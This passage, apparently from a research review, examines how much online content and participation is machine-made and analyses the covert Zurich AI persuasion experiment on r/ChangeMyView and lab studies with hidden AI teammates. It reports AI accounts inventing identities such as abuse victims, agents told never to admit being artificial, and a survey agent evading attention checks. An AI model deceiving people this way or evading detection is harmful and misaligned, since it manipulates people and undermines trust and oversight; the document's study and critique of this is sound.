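true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.60 flags 300 of 10,000 posts, or 3%. The true share of machine-made posts is then 0.01 / 0.58, or about 1.7%, which is around 172 posts. The detector catches 103 of them. People wrote the other 197 flagged posts.

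If the specificity is 0.97 instead, false alarms alone would produce 300 flags, and the estimate drops to zero. If it is 0.99, the estimate is 3.4%, which is more machine posts than the detector flagged. Collecting more posts would not narrow this range.

Researchers can measure specificity by running a detector on texts from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag is a false alarm. Sensitivity is harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates on old essays but no false-negative rate, because nobody knew which of the later applicants had used AI.

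Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran a detector on 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. It put 23.16% of them in its highest class, "AI-generated", but also 6.56% of posts from 2012 to 2022, which implies a specificity of about 0.934. The corrected share is 17.8% if the detector catches every AI-generated post and about 25% if it catches 72% of them. The raw figure isn't far off, but only because false alarms and misses happen to offset each other.

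Detectors are more reliable for tracking changes in the share of AI text than for estimating the share itself. If a detector's error rates stay the same, its false alarms largely cancel out when researchers compare two dates. A steep rise in flagged text is therefore good evidence of a rise in AI text, unless people have begun to write more like chatbots.

### Forums and social networks

For *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on comments from 51 large Reddit forums. They collected 38 million comments from 2022 to 2024 but scored only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because detectors do badly on short comments. They counted a comment as machine-made only if its score reached 0.99.

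The share peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and at 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice that July. The five discussion forums, which included r/politics and r/changemyview, had the lowest shares. Their highest monthly share was 1.28%, in r/politics.

La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative, and lowering the detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles it. The estimate is probably a lower bound for most forums, but it may not be for r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging comments before ChatGPT came out. Those comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. The researchers suspect that older text generators wrote them, but teenagers pasting the same line over and over seem at least as likely a source, since a test of predictability would flag repetitive text.

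The data also end in December 2024, before much of the improvement in models and before software agents that can run an account by themselves became common.

More recent figures come from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Its browser extension scanned posts as users scrolled past them. PPC Land reports results for 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, collected between late April and early July 2026 from users who agreed to share their data.

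| Posts scanned | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| Reddit, replies | 1.9% |
| Reddit, top-level posts | 11.6% |
| Reddit, all | 4.4% |
| X, all | 10.0% |
| LinkedIn, posts over 250 words | more than 40% |

Reddit's overall rate mostly reflects the mix of replies and other posts, because replies made up 72% of what the extension scanned there. The rate for replies, which was the lowest, is more useful for studying machines that argue with people, while the rate for top-level posts is more useful for studying what sets a thread's topic.

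Pangram puts its false-positive rate at one in 10,000. If that holds for casual replies, correcting for false positives hardly changes these figures. If the rate on replies were 1%, more than half of the flagged replies would be false positives. Visokay and colleagues provide some outside support for the company's claim. They ran a later version of the detector on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. But web pages are longer and tidier than most Reddit replies, so the result may not carry over.

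How the sample biases the figures is less settled. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, considers them a lower bound because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. But the figures could be too high if people install the detector because their feeds are full of AI text, or use it to check accounts they already suspect. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector*, a study with a similar extension, could provide a useful comparison because it admits participants to its scans of X and LinkedIn by invitation only.

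Estimates of AI use in LinkedIn posts depend heavily on which posts are sampled, so three different figures could all be roughly right. Wu and colleagues estimated 23% for posts of at least 50 words, and the detection company Pangram estimated more than 40% for posts over 250 words. Another detection company, Originality.ai, labelled 53.7% of 3,368 long posts by 99 influential people "likely AI", according to PPC Land.

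### A corrected estimate for the web

The most careful correction for detector errors concerns web pages rather than posts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The 95% credible interval is 22.9% to 24.4%, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right.

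They ran Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's classifier, on every page, and Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable the text is, on pages with English text. They estimated each detector's false-positive rate separately by language, length, type of site and how central the site is to the web, rather than assuming a single rate. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a test set, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A study that assumed the test set's 1% rate would therefore have overestimated the amount of AI text.

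Sensitivity is the weaker part of the estimate. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of AI text in English, depending on the test set, and many of those texts came from 2023 models. When the researchers fitted their model to the web pages, the sensitivity and specificity of Binoculars, the second detector, summed to roughly one, so it flagged AI pages about as often as human pages. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the 1.5-point interval.

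A comparison with the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* supports the same conclusion. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same free detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages from a month later. Pew apparently set a stricter threshold, since its detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, compared with 5.2% of early .com pages in Visokay and colleagues' study. Pew also didn't correct for missed pages. For both figures to be right, Pew's detector would have to catch only about 28% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues count. That is possible if AI only touched up many of those pages, but then the two studies are measuring rather different things.

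Estimates for new pages are even higher. Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, and another team put the share at about 35% for new websites by mid-2025. These figures are compatible with 10% for all pages. For example, if 30% of pages are new, a third of those contain AI text, and the older ones contain none, the overall share is 10%. The figure for new pages describes what people are publishing now, so it will be higher than the figure for all pages, which includes older ones.

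The share of pages with AI text doesn't measure how much of it people read. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Averaged over the whole period, the most central group held 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the PageRank, which is roughly the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there.

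By a rough calculation from their figures, weighting each group by its PageRank instead of its number of pages lowers the overall share from 24% to between 15% and 21%. PageRank only approximates what people read, because it assumes they click links at random. Comment counts within a forum also fail to measure readership, since an ignored reply at the bottom of a thread counts as much as one that thousands of people read. Pangram's extension comes closer to measuring exposure because it counts posts that appeared on someone's screen.

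The web estimates can't supply the missing figures for forums either. Common Crawl misses much of social media, and when it captures a comment thread, the detector scores the whole page as one text.

### From machine text to machine participants

None of these percentages is the share of participants who are machines. On LinkedIn, people mostly post AI text under their own names, which makes it AI-assisted writing. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues found that about 2% of active users produced all the machine text they detected, and that it made up 10% to 40% of those users' comments. A fully automated account would probably show a higher share, even with a strict detection threshold. These users look more like people who sometimes use a chatbot, but the detector misses too much AI text to confirm this.

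If most flagged text comes from people using AI assistance, machine participants would account for well under 2% of Reddit's longer replies. This is a guess about the average, so one operator could still post half the replies in a single thread. It also does not cover comments of fewer than 50 words.

Traffic statistics are even further from a count of participants. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic, in which bots made 61.9% of requests in August 2026. Bots that fetch a page for a search engine or chatbot don't take part in any discussion.

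One way to classify accounts rather than single texts is to pool everything an account has posted. The detector from the earlier example has a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.60. If its errors were independent and each account had 20 long comments, it would flag five or more comments from fewer than one in 20,000 human accounts, and from nearly every account that posts only machine text. In practice errors cluster, because a trait that makes one of a person's comments look like AI, such as a formal style, tends to recur in their other comments. Pooling helps much less with those people, and it can't distinguish a machine from someone who runs every comment through a chatbot.

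Account behaviour provides evidence that doesn't depend on wording. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that combines text with profile details and the order in which an account posts, replies and shares. The detector converts that order into a string of letters and measures how much the string can be compressed. Automated accounts often follow repetitive routines, which compress more than people's varied habits. Other signals include simultaneous bursts of activity across several accounts and unusually dense links between them.

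These methods may be less accurate on a live forum than their developers report. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests make detectors look better than they are, because the human accounts in them are a random sample. A fairer test would use people who post as often as bots do. Bot behaviour also changes, so detectors trained on last year's accounts lose accuracy. A single account can also alternate between human and automated control, as the timing of posts on Moltbook showed.

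Coordination is separate from automation. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) connects accounts that share the same web addresses, hashtags, images or near-identical text more often than chance would explain. One shared link is weak evidence, since thousands of people may post the same news story, but dozens of obscure links in common are hard to explain without a common operator or at least a common plan.

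Searching for identical or nearly identical text works on a very large scale. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) uses a set of 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, with 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026. The method finds copying whether a language model, a simple script or a group of people did it, but it would miss an operator who has a language model reword each post. *TeleTwin* (2026) makes the same point about most current methods, which depend on surface overlap such as copied text, repeated hashtags or close timing.

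An account's text is evidence of whether AI wrote the words, its behaviour is evidence of whether software runs it, and its coordination with other accounts is evidence of whether they share an operator. A good estimate of the number of undisclosed machine participants would need all three kinds of evidence for the same accounts, plus a set of accounts already known to be human or machine, for instance through identity verification. Platforms hold login and device records that would help, but outside researchers rarely see them.

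### Machines among survey respondents

Machines can also get into the data that researchers use to measure harm. Researchers can't measure beliefs and trust by crawling web pages, so they use surveys, often of people they recruit and pay online.

*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) describes an AI agent that answers surveys while keeping up a consistent invented identity. The agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions that researchers include to catch bots and careless people. Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, between 10 and 52 machine responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate led. Few responses are needed when a poll is close. In a poll of 1,500 people that splits 51% to 49%, the lead is 30 people, so 31 fake responses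 for the other candidate reverse it.

We can't infer how many survey respondents are machines from the fact that a machine can pass attention checks. Companies that supply survey participants can also check identities, devices and payment details, so a machine that passes every attention check may still never reach the survey. The number is harder to estimate in a survey than on a forum, because a ticked box has no text for a detector to score. Written answers can be scored, but they are usually short, and human respondents also use chatbots to write them.

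The damage depends on how the machines answer. Suppose that 5% of respondents are machines and 2% of people hold some false belief. If the machines answer yes half the time, 4.4% of respondents will appear to hold the belief, more than double the true rate. Surveys of rare beliefs are therefore especially vulnerable.

Machines that answer at random distort the result of a randomised experiment only slightly, because they end up equally in both arms. If they make up 5% of respondents, a true effect of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.475. Machines that guess what the researchers expect distort the result much more, and Westwood found that the agent could infer a study's hypothesis and answer accordingly. If that 5% instead answered as though machine comments had an effect of 20 points, the measured effect would be about 1.5 points, three times the true one. Most of the apparent harm in a study of hidden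 machines could therefore come from machines among its own respondents.

Researchers can reduce the risk by recruiting people through postal addresses, interviewing them in person or using panels that verify identity. These methods all cost more per person than an open online panel, which is a problem for studies that need very large samples to detect small effects.

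## Covert field experiments on real forums

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers used accounts that looked like ordinary people's and counted how often a reply changed someone's view. Because they ran these accounts, they knew for certain that the accounts were machines, which detectors can only estimate. They never published a full paper. Their main account of the results is an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*, which they wrote while the experiment was still running. It reports that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

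### How the accounts worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, first screened each new post and removed those that required knowledge of events after December 2023 to answer, since the models that wrote the replies might not know about those events. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.

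In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-aligned condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on comments that had changed minds on the forum, so that its replies would fit in.

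The models drafted 16 replies to each post. A judge model compared the drafts in pairs, eliminating one from each pair, until one remained. An account then posted that reply after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than 10. The delay would have avoided the inhuman speed that gave away the GPT-3 account on AskReddit.

The measure of success was the delta (∆), a symbol that posters on r/ChangeMyView award to a comment that changed their view. *Change My View* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, distinguishes three things a delta can record. The poster may abandon the view, qualify it, or merely concede that the other side has a point.

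A thread that the Zurich researchers reproduce shows how little a comment may need to do to earn a delta. The poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. One comment earned a delta by warning that unequal pay would breed resentment, and the poster thanked the commenter for raising factors they had ignored. Another comment earned a delta by proposing higher pay for all teachers, which the poster could welcome while still wanting physics teachers to earn the most.

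| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The baseline covers only people's direct replies to a post. The forum's rules require these replies to challenge the poster's view in some way. The baseline also credits a reply with any delta awarded in the discussion underneath it, which favors the humans.

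### What was randomised

The researchers randomised posts between the three kinds of AI comment, so their design best supports comparisons among those three. Personalised comments beat generic ones by 1.2 percentage points. If the conditions were about equal in size, as the widths of the published intervals suggest, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +9.5 points. A study of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more. It therefore found no detectable benefit from profiling people by their posting history, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

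The generic comments beat the community-aligned ones by about 8 points, a barely significant difference. Sounding like a regular member apparently didn't help, though the extra training may have made the model argue worse.

Nobody randomised AI comments against human ones, and the two differed in much more than authorship. The AI comment was the best of 16 drafts and answered a post that had passed the filter, while the human average includes short, hasty comments. The political scientist Kevin Munger makes this objection in *do not worry about ethical implications*, noting that very few people will put in the time to write as much as a model can.

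The researchers' personalised AI comments did better than 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. These experienced persuaders presumably make an effort, and the researchers also found that the AI's advantage didn't come from replying sooner. But effort and length probably still explain much of that advantage, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length.

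The comparison is also flawed because the experiment had no condition in which the AI told the truth about itself. Some accounts made up life stories, and a well-chosen false story may be more persuasive than an honest argument, whoever writes it. A fair test would compare these comments with ones written by people equally willing to lie.

### The posts that disappeared

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the other 583 (55%) had since been deleted. Munger calls this post-treatment bias, because whether a post stayed in the data could depend on what happened after the AI commented. The forum's moderators remove posts whose authors never reply or seem unwilling to reconsider, and such authors are unlikely to award deltas. The remaining posts would then overrepresent people who were easy to persuade.

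The effect of dropping 583 posts can be bounded by assuming that none of them produced a delta. If the conditions were equal in size, the 478 remaining comments earned about 70 deltas, a rate of 14.6%. Including the dropped posts lowers the rate to 70 out of 1,061, or about 6.6%. The personalised condition drops to about 8%, the generic one to 7.6% and the community-aligned one to 4%. The interval for that last figure, roughly 2.4% to 6.5%, includes the human baseline.

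The human baseline would need the same treatment, however, and the researchers don't say whether it includes comments under deleted posts. If it doesn't, adding them with no deltas would lower it to perhaps 1.2%, and the AI would still be about five times as successful. If it does, the fair comparison is 6.6% for the AI with 2.7% for humans, and the headline "three to six times" shrinks to between one and a half and three times. The AI comes out ahead overall even on the assumption least favourable to it, so Munger's suggestion that the deletions could explain the entire effect looks too strong.

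Another set of totals gives a rough check. The researchers later wrote on Reddit that their accounts had earned 137 deltas, and 404 Media counted 1,783 comments, which gives a rate of 7.7%. If about 70 of those deltas belong to the 478 analysed posts, the remaining 1,305 comments earned 67, or about 5%, which is about a third of the rate for the analysed posts. This suggests that the accounts' overall rate was closer to 6.6% than to 14.6%. Some of the remaining comments may date from outside the period that the abstract covers, so the 5% isn't a rate for the deleted posts themselves.

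Under the analysis plan, which Munger quotes, the researchers would also delete any comment that turned out to be ethically problematic or mentioned that AI had written it, and exclude the post from the analysis. How often they did this is unknown. The rule matters for their claim that users never raised concerns about AI authorship, because they would have deleted the comments most likely to raise such concerns.

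### What a delta leaves out

Even a perfectly measured delta rate would not measure harm. A delta records that a poster conceded something at the time. The researchers didn't check whether the AI's claims were true, or ask posters weeks later what they believed. Some of the 137 deltas may have come from posters who dropped a mistaken belief, which would be a benefit, and others from posters who accepted an invented anecdote as evidence.

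They also didn't measure how the comments affected people who read the threads without posting, whether members came to trust each other less, or whether the arguments on the forum grew more alike. The accounts posted too little for the experiment to show much about effects on a whole community. According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), they posted 10 to 15 times a day on a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day, or about 0.2% of the total.

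Posters on r/ChangeMyView are also unusual because they ask strangers to change their minds. Persuasion is probably harder where nobody has asked for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot slip political arguments into everyday conversations. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

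The Zurich experiment is therefore good evidence that models from 2024 could join a debate forum, pass for people well enough to keep going for months, and win concessions at least as often as the average commenter. But it lacked nearly everything needed to measure net harm. It had no randomly chosen threads without the AI comment, with a human-written comment in its place, or with the same comment labeled as AI-written.

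### What the accounts wrote

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, with a median length of 226 words. In 42.9% of comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma. These identities were all invented, because a language model wrote the comments. The account appealed to an outside source, such as a law or a study, in 74.8% of comments and to personal experience in 64.7%. Formal credentials, which are easier to check than personal experience, appeared in only 3.9%.

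A language model, Llama 3.3, assigned these labels. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. The 64.7% figure for personal experience looks less reliable, because it may include general assertions about life. Two of the comments they print as examples of personal experience, one about school detentions and one about 25-year-olds without life skills, contain no first-person claim in the excerpts shown.

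Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the accounts claimed authority and disagreed with posters much more often than people on the forum do. They took the human figures from earlier studies rather than from the same threads, so differences in topic or coding could explain part of the gap.

The archive doesn't record each comment's condition, so it can't be used to tell whether the invented identities worked. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests that the fake identities were part of the personalisation. That is possible, but the personalised condition gave the models a profile of the poster, not a character to play. And if false identities had been both common in that condition and highly effective, the personalised comments should have outperformed the generic ones more clearly.

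The published counts differ, but most of the differences have plausible explanations. The researchers launched 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could still post but nobody else could see their posts. The other 13 are the ones the moderators listed as active. The archive has 33 authors, so it must include most of the banned accounts. It has 251 fewer comments than the total of 1,783, probably because of deletions. 404 Media reported that hundreds of comments disappeared overnight after the story broke.

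The archive covers 1,515 threads in five forums, compared with the abstract's 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView alone. The experiment continued after the abstract was written, which may explain part of the gap, and posts on other forums may explain a little more. The delta totals are more consistent. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account, or 78 to 156 for 13 accounts, and the total of 137 is within that range.

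The accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so they seem to have argued almost entirely through one comment per thread. In most laboratory studies of AI persuasion, the model argues over a whole conversation.

### Discovery and the response

Reddit's automated spam filters stopped 62% of the accounts early on, but nobody identified the remaining 13. The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, in a message to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and told the forum's members on 26 April. Their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed the 13 accounts so that people could look up what the AI had written to them.

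The researchers saw the lack of suspicion as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But some members may have had suspicions and kept quiet because they thought Rule 3, one of the forum's rules for comments, stopped them from calling someone a bot. The moderators' post reassured members that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking this rule.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company banned all the accounts. Reddit was also preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that Reddit had since refined its automated detection.

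The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers decided not to publish after the story was in the news.

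Responsibility for the experiment remained unclear. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The study's abstract, however, cites approval from the university's ethics committee.

### The ethics dispute

The researchers argued that the study had to be covert to be realistic. People who know they are in a persuasion study may read more warily, and real manipulators won't ask for consent, so in their view only a study of unaware users could show what manipulators might achieve. They added that they had checked every comment for harm and posted very little by the forum's standards. They also objected to the word "bots", because a person reviewed and posted each comment. They later issued a full apology and said they regretted the discomfort the study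 might have caused.

Checking the comments for harm seems to have ruled out little. The Decoder found one account claiming to have worked as a surrogate mother and another arguing for killing people born with severe disabilities. The moderators quoted a comment in which an account described being the victim of statutory rape at 15. The researchers had also falsely told the profiling model that users "have provided informed consent", so that it would not raise ethical or privacy concerns.

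Beyond the content, the moderators objected that no one had asked their permission, which they would have refused. They said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in the original plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. They also doubted that the experiment was necessary, since OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving anyone who hadn't consented.

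This last argument is only partly convincing. A downloaded copy can show how readers rate an AI's argument, but not how an unsuspecting poster responds to it. Tools such as *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* also let researchers recruit users on Reddit and get their consent there. But those users would know they were in a study, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified when research has high social value. If so, the quality of the design is an ethical question, and the defence is weakest on that point. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo: "Bad science is bad ethics." The researchers could have written some of the comments themselves, or hired people to, and compared those with the AI's in a randomised test. That would have needed no more secrecy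 and would have answered their main question far better. They could also have told the models not to claim any personal history. As it was, hundreds of people unknowingly argued with machines, and the researchers still couldn't fairly compare AI with humans.

Critics also disagreed with the university about whether the experiment did harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, cited the distress in the forum's discussion as evidence of harm. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether members would now trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported both reactions and noted that trust was a theme in some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the moderators'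 announcement.

Researchers could in principle answer Gilbert's question with a difference-in-differences study of posts, deltas and bot accusations, because the announcement has an exact date. No one seems to have published such a study. The bots had written only about 0.2% of the forum's posts, so any sudden change would reflect the news about them much more than their removal. The comparison forums would be a weak point because their members read the same headlines. Accusations would also be an imperfect measure if members still think the rules forbid making them.

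### Other experiments with undisclosed machines

An earlier field experiment did randomly assign human and machine writing, but in emails to legislators rather than on a forum. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, to about 7,000 US state legislators. They reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that the response rate was lower for GPT-3's emails, but by less than two percentage points on average.

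GPT-3 is now obsolete, so the size of the gap in reply rates is mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it isolates the effect of who wrote the message. But the experiment measured replies, and a reply doesn't show that a legislator took the message seriously or voted differently. The result does suggest that offices that count letters to gauge public opinion could have been miscounting for years.

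In their Reddit award experiment, Oda and colleagues randomised disclosure instead. The same software ran both the "human" and the bot accounts, controlling a web browser and choosing compliments at random. An apparent person might praise a user's "clear reasoning and logic" when no one had read the post. Any difference in people's reactions therefore came from what they believed about the account.

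The account that appeared human got more replies than the declared bot. It got fewer replies when it announced a lottery win than when it praised people's logic (p = 0.003) or moral integrity (p = 0.038). So an undisclosed bot can get people to spend time thanking a person who doesn't exist, which is a small harm but one that matters if it happens on a large scale.

One result suggested a possible benefit, but as Oda and colleagues acknowledge, it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After an apparent human praised someone's moral integrity, that person's later posts received more votes than those of people who got no award (uncorrected p = 0.048). The experiment also avoided politics, mental health and other sensitive subjects, so it provides little evidence about the debates where people most fear machine influence.

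Oda and colleagues considered leaving an AI-written public comment with each award so that they could study bystanders. They dropped the idea because GPT-4's comments were generic and repetitive, and they feared that these would annoy people. The Zurich team produced comments that passed for human with models of about the same generation, so the difference was probably in the method. Generating sixteen drafts, having a judge choose among them and letting the model invent a past seem to have helped a lot.

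The award experiment also lacked informed consent, but its researchers had ethical approval from the London School of Economics and were open about the deception in their paper. They planned to inform users in a public Reddit post once the study was published. They chose not to collect more data to strengthen their results, because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone. Reddit shadow-banned two of their "human" accounts six months into the experiment.

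The award study was originally part of a larger project. In *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots*, Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2025) planned similar tests on Wikipedia and on DonorsChoose, a site where people fund classroom projects, using donations as well as awards and comments. People would have run the human accounts by hand and every bot would have been labeled, so neither test would have involved an undisclosed bot. Results from those two sites do not appear to have been published.

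## Laboratory groups with a hidden machine member

Laboratory experiments can include the human-only comparison that the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView lacked. Researchers can also question every member of a group afterwards, including the person who said least, whereas the Zurich team could only count deltas.

Consent is better too, though incomplete. The 905 people in the team experiment by Yan and colleagues agreed to join a study of online collaboration and learned only at the end that some of their teammates had been AI. The researchers report that nobody complained. The control groups may also not be free of AI, since some people who sign up online may be using chatbots themselves.

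This design sacrifices realism. The participants were strangers who chatted for ten minutes and earned about £9 an hour. They had no reputation to protect and little reason to care how the discussion went. Their exposure to AI was also very high, since one of the three team members was an agent.

### Supportive and contrarian teammates

Each participant in the team experiment worked on one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items after a plane crash in the snow, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot. They did the task alone, discussed it with their team and then did it alone again. The AI agents checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time. Yan and colleagues prompted the supportive agents to encourage people and build consensus, and the contrarian ones to question and disagree. They prompted every agent to write casually, with occasional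 mistakes, and never to admit to being artificial.

Participants didn't know that AI might be present, and the two raters who scored the discussions didn't know which teams included it. The table gives differences from all-human teams, in standard deviations.

| Team | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one supportive agent | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
| Two people, one contrarian agent | −0.67 | −0.86 |
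| One person, two contrarian agents | −0.88 | Not significant after correction |

Satisfaction with the team also fell by 0.4 to 0.5 SD in both kinds of contrarian team, but neither drop was significant after correction for multiple testing.

The significant effects are large, but the comparison can't show that the machine caused them, because nobody in the all-human teams had instructions to disagree. A person who spent ten minutes contradicting two strangers would presumably make them uncomfortable too. Isolating the machine's effect would require a comparison with teams that included such a person.

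The reported effects may also describe only one of the three tasks. The statistical model lets each effect differ by task, and the main figures in such a model usually describe one reference task rather than the average of all three. The estimate for teams with one contrarian agent has about 64 degrees of freedom, which here roughly track the number of teams behind an estimate. That is much closer to the number of teams in one task than in all three.

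The analysis could also hide harm because Yan and colleagues excluded 67 people who wrote too little during the discussion. If contrarian agents made some people go quiet, the people they affected most are missing from the results.

Discomfort is also different from epistemic harm. On the survival ranking, the only task with a correct answer, people who worked with two supportive agents improved by 0.62 SD more than people in all-human teams, and those with one contrarian agent improved even more. Since supportive and contrarian agents both helped, disagreement probably isn't the whole explanation. The exercise is a classic from the 1980s, so the experts' ranking may have been in the model's training data. On the other two tasks, no kind of agent reliably changed the quality of people's own work.

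### Spotting the machine

A second analysis by Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, looks more closely at how people judged their teammates, using 1,572 judgments from 786 people. The enrolment of 905, the tasks and the pilot figures all match the team experiment, so this is evidently the same data and not an independent replication.

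In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell AIs from humans by comparing how often they say "AI" about each. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers from someone who doesn't favour either answer. Participants had a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.257.

In the raw counts, excluding "not sure" answers, participants were right 54% of the time, while always answering "human" would have been right 56% of the time. The teammate was an AI in 44% of all these judgments, and in 47% of those where the participant answered "AI". On a forum where only one account in a hundred is a machine, accusations this inaccurate would fall almost entirely on people.

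Participants seem to have looked for the wrong signs. They were more suspicious of teammates who replied quickly, but the agents were, if anything, slower than people. A conversational style made participants less likely to suspect a teammate, although the agents wrote more conversationally than the humans did. The agents also used a more positive tone, a more varied vocabulary and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but these differences were hard to notice in a live chat.

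A statistical model that used such features did far better. In 149 teams of two people and one agent, it picked out the agent 95% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. Its AUC was 0.983, which means a randomly chosen agent scored higher than a randomly chosen person about 98% of the time. Removing the timing information made no difference.

The chats contained enough information to identify the machines, but the 95% figure is a poor guide to what a platform could achieve. Yan and colleagues trained the model on labelled chats with agents that all ran on the same few prompts, and the model could rely on each team having exactly one agent. A moderator has no labels, doesn't know how many machines there are, and faces operators who can change their prompts at any time.

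The researchers also report that detection was "uniformly poor across participants", with no sign that AI literacy, age or education helped. The data don't show that it was uniformly poor, because each person judged only two teammates, far too few to tell a skilled detector from a lucky one. Some people may be good at detection, and an experiment in which each participant judged fifty accounts could identify them.

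Participants had no reason to suspect AI, but a warning may not help much. Students in the Thanksgiving threads had been warned, and they suspected AI about equally often whether or not it was present.

### Generous bots and misplaced trust

Failing to recognise a machine matters more if the machine behaves differently from people. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, tested this with a game about choosing whom to trust. In each round, a "selector" receives 10 points and either keeps them or invests them in one of two candidates. The investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returns however much they had decided to. Before choosing, the selector can ask each candidate a question. Everyone plays many rounds with different partners, so selectors can learn what candidates are generally like but can't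 build a relationship with any of them.

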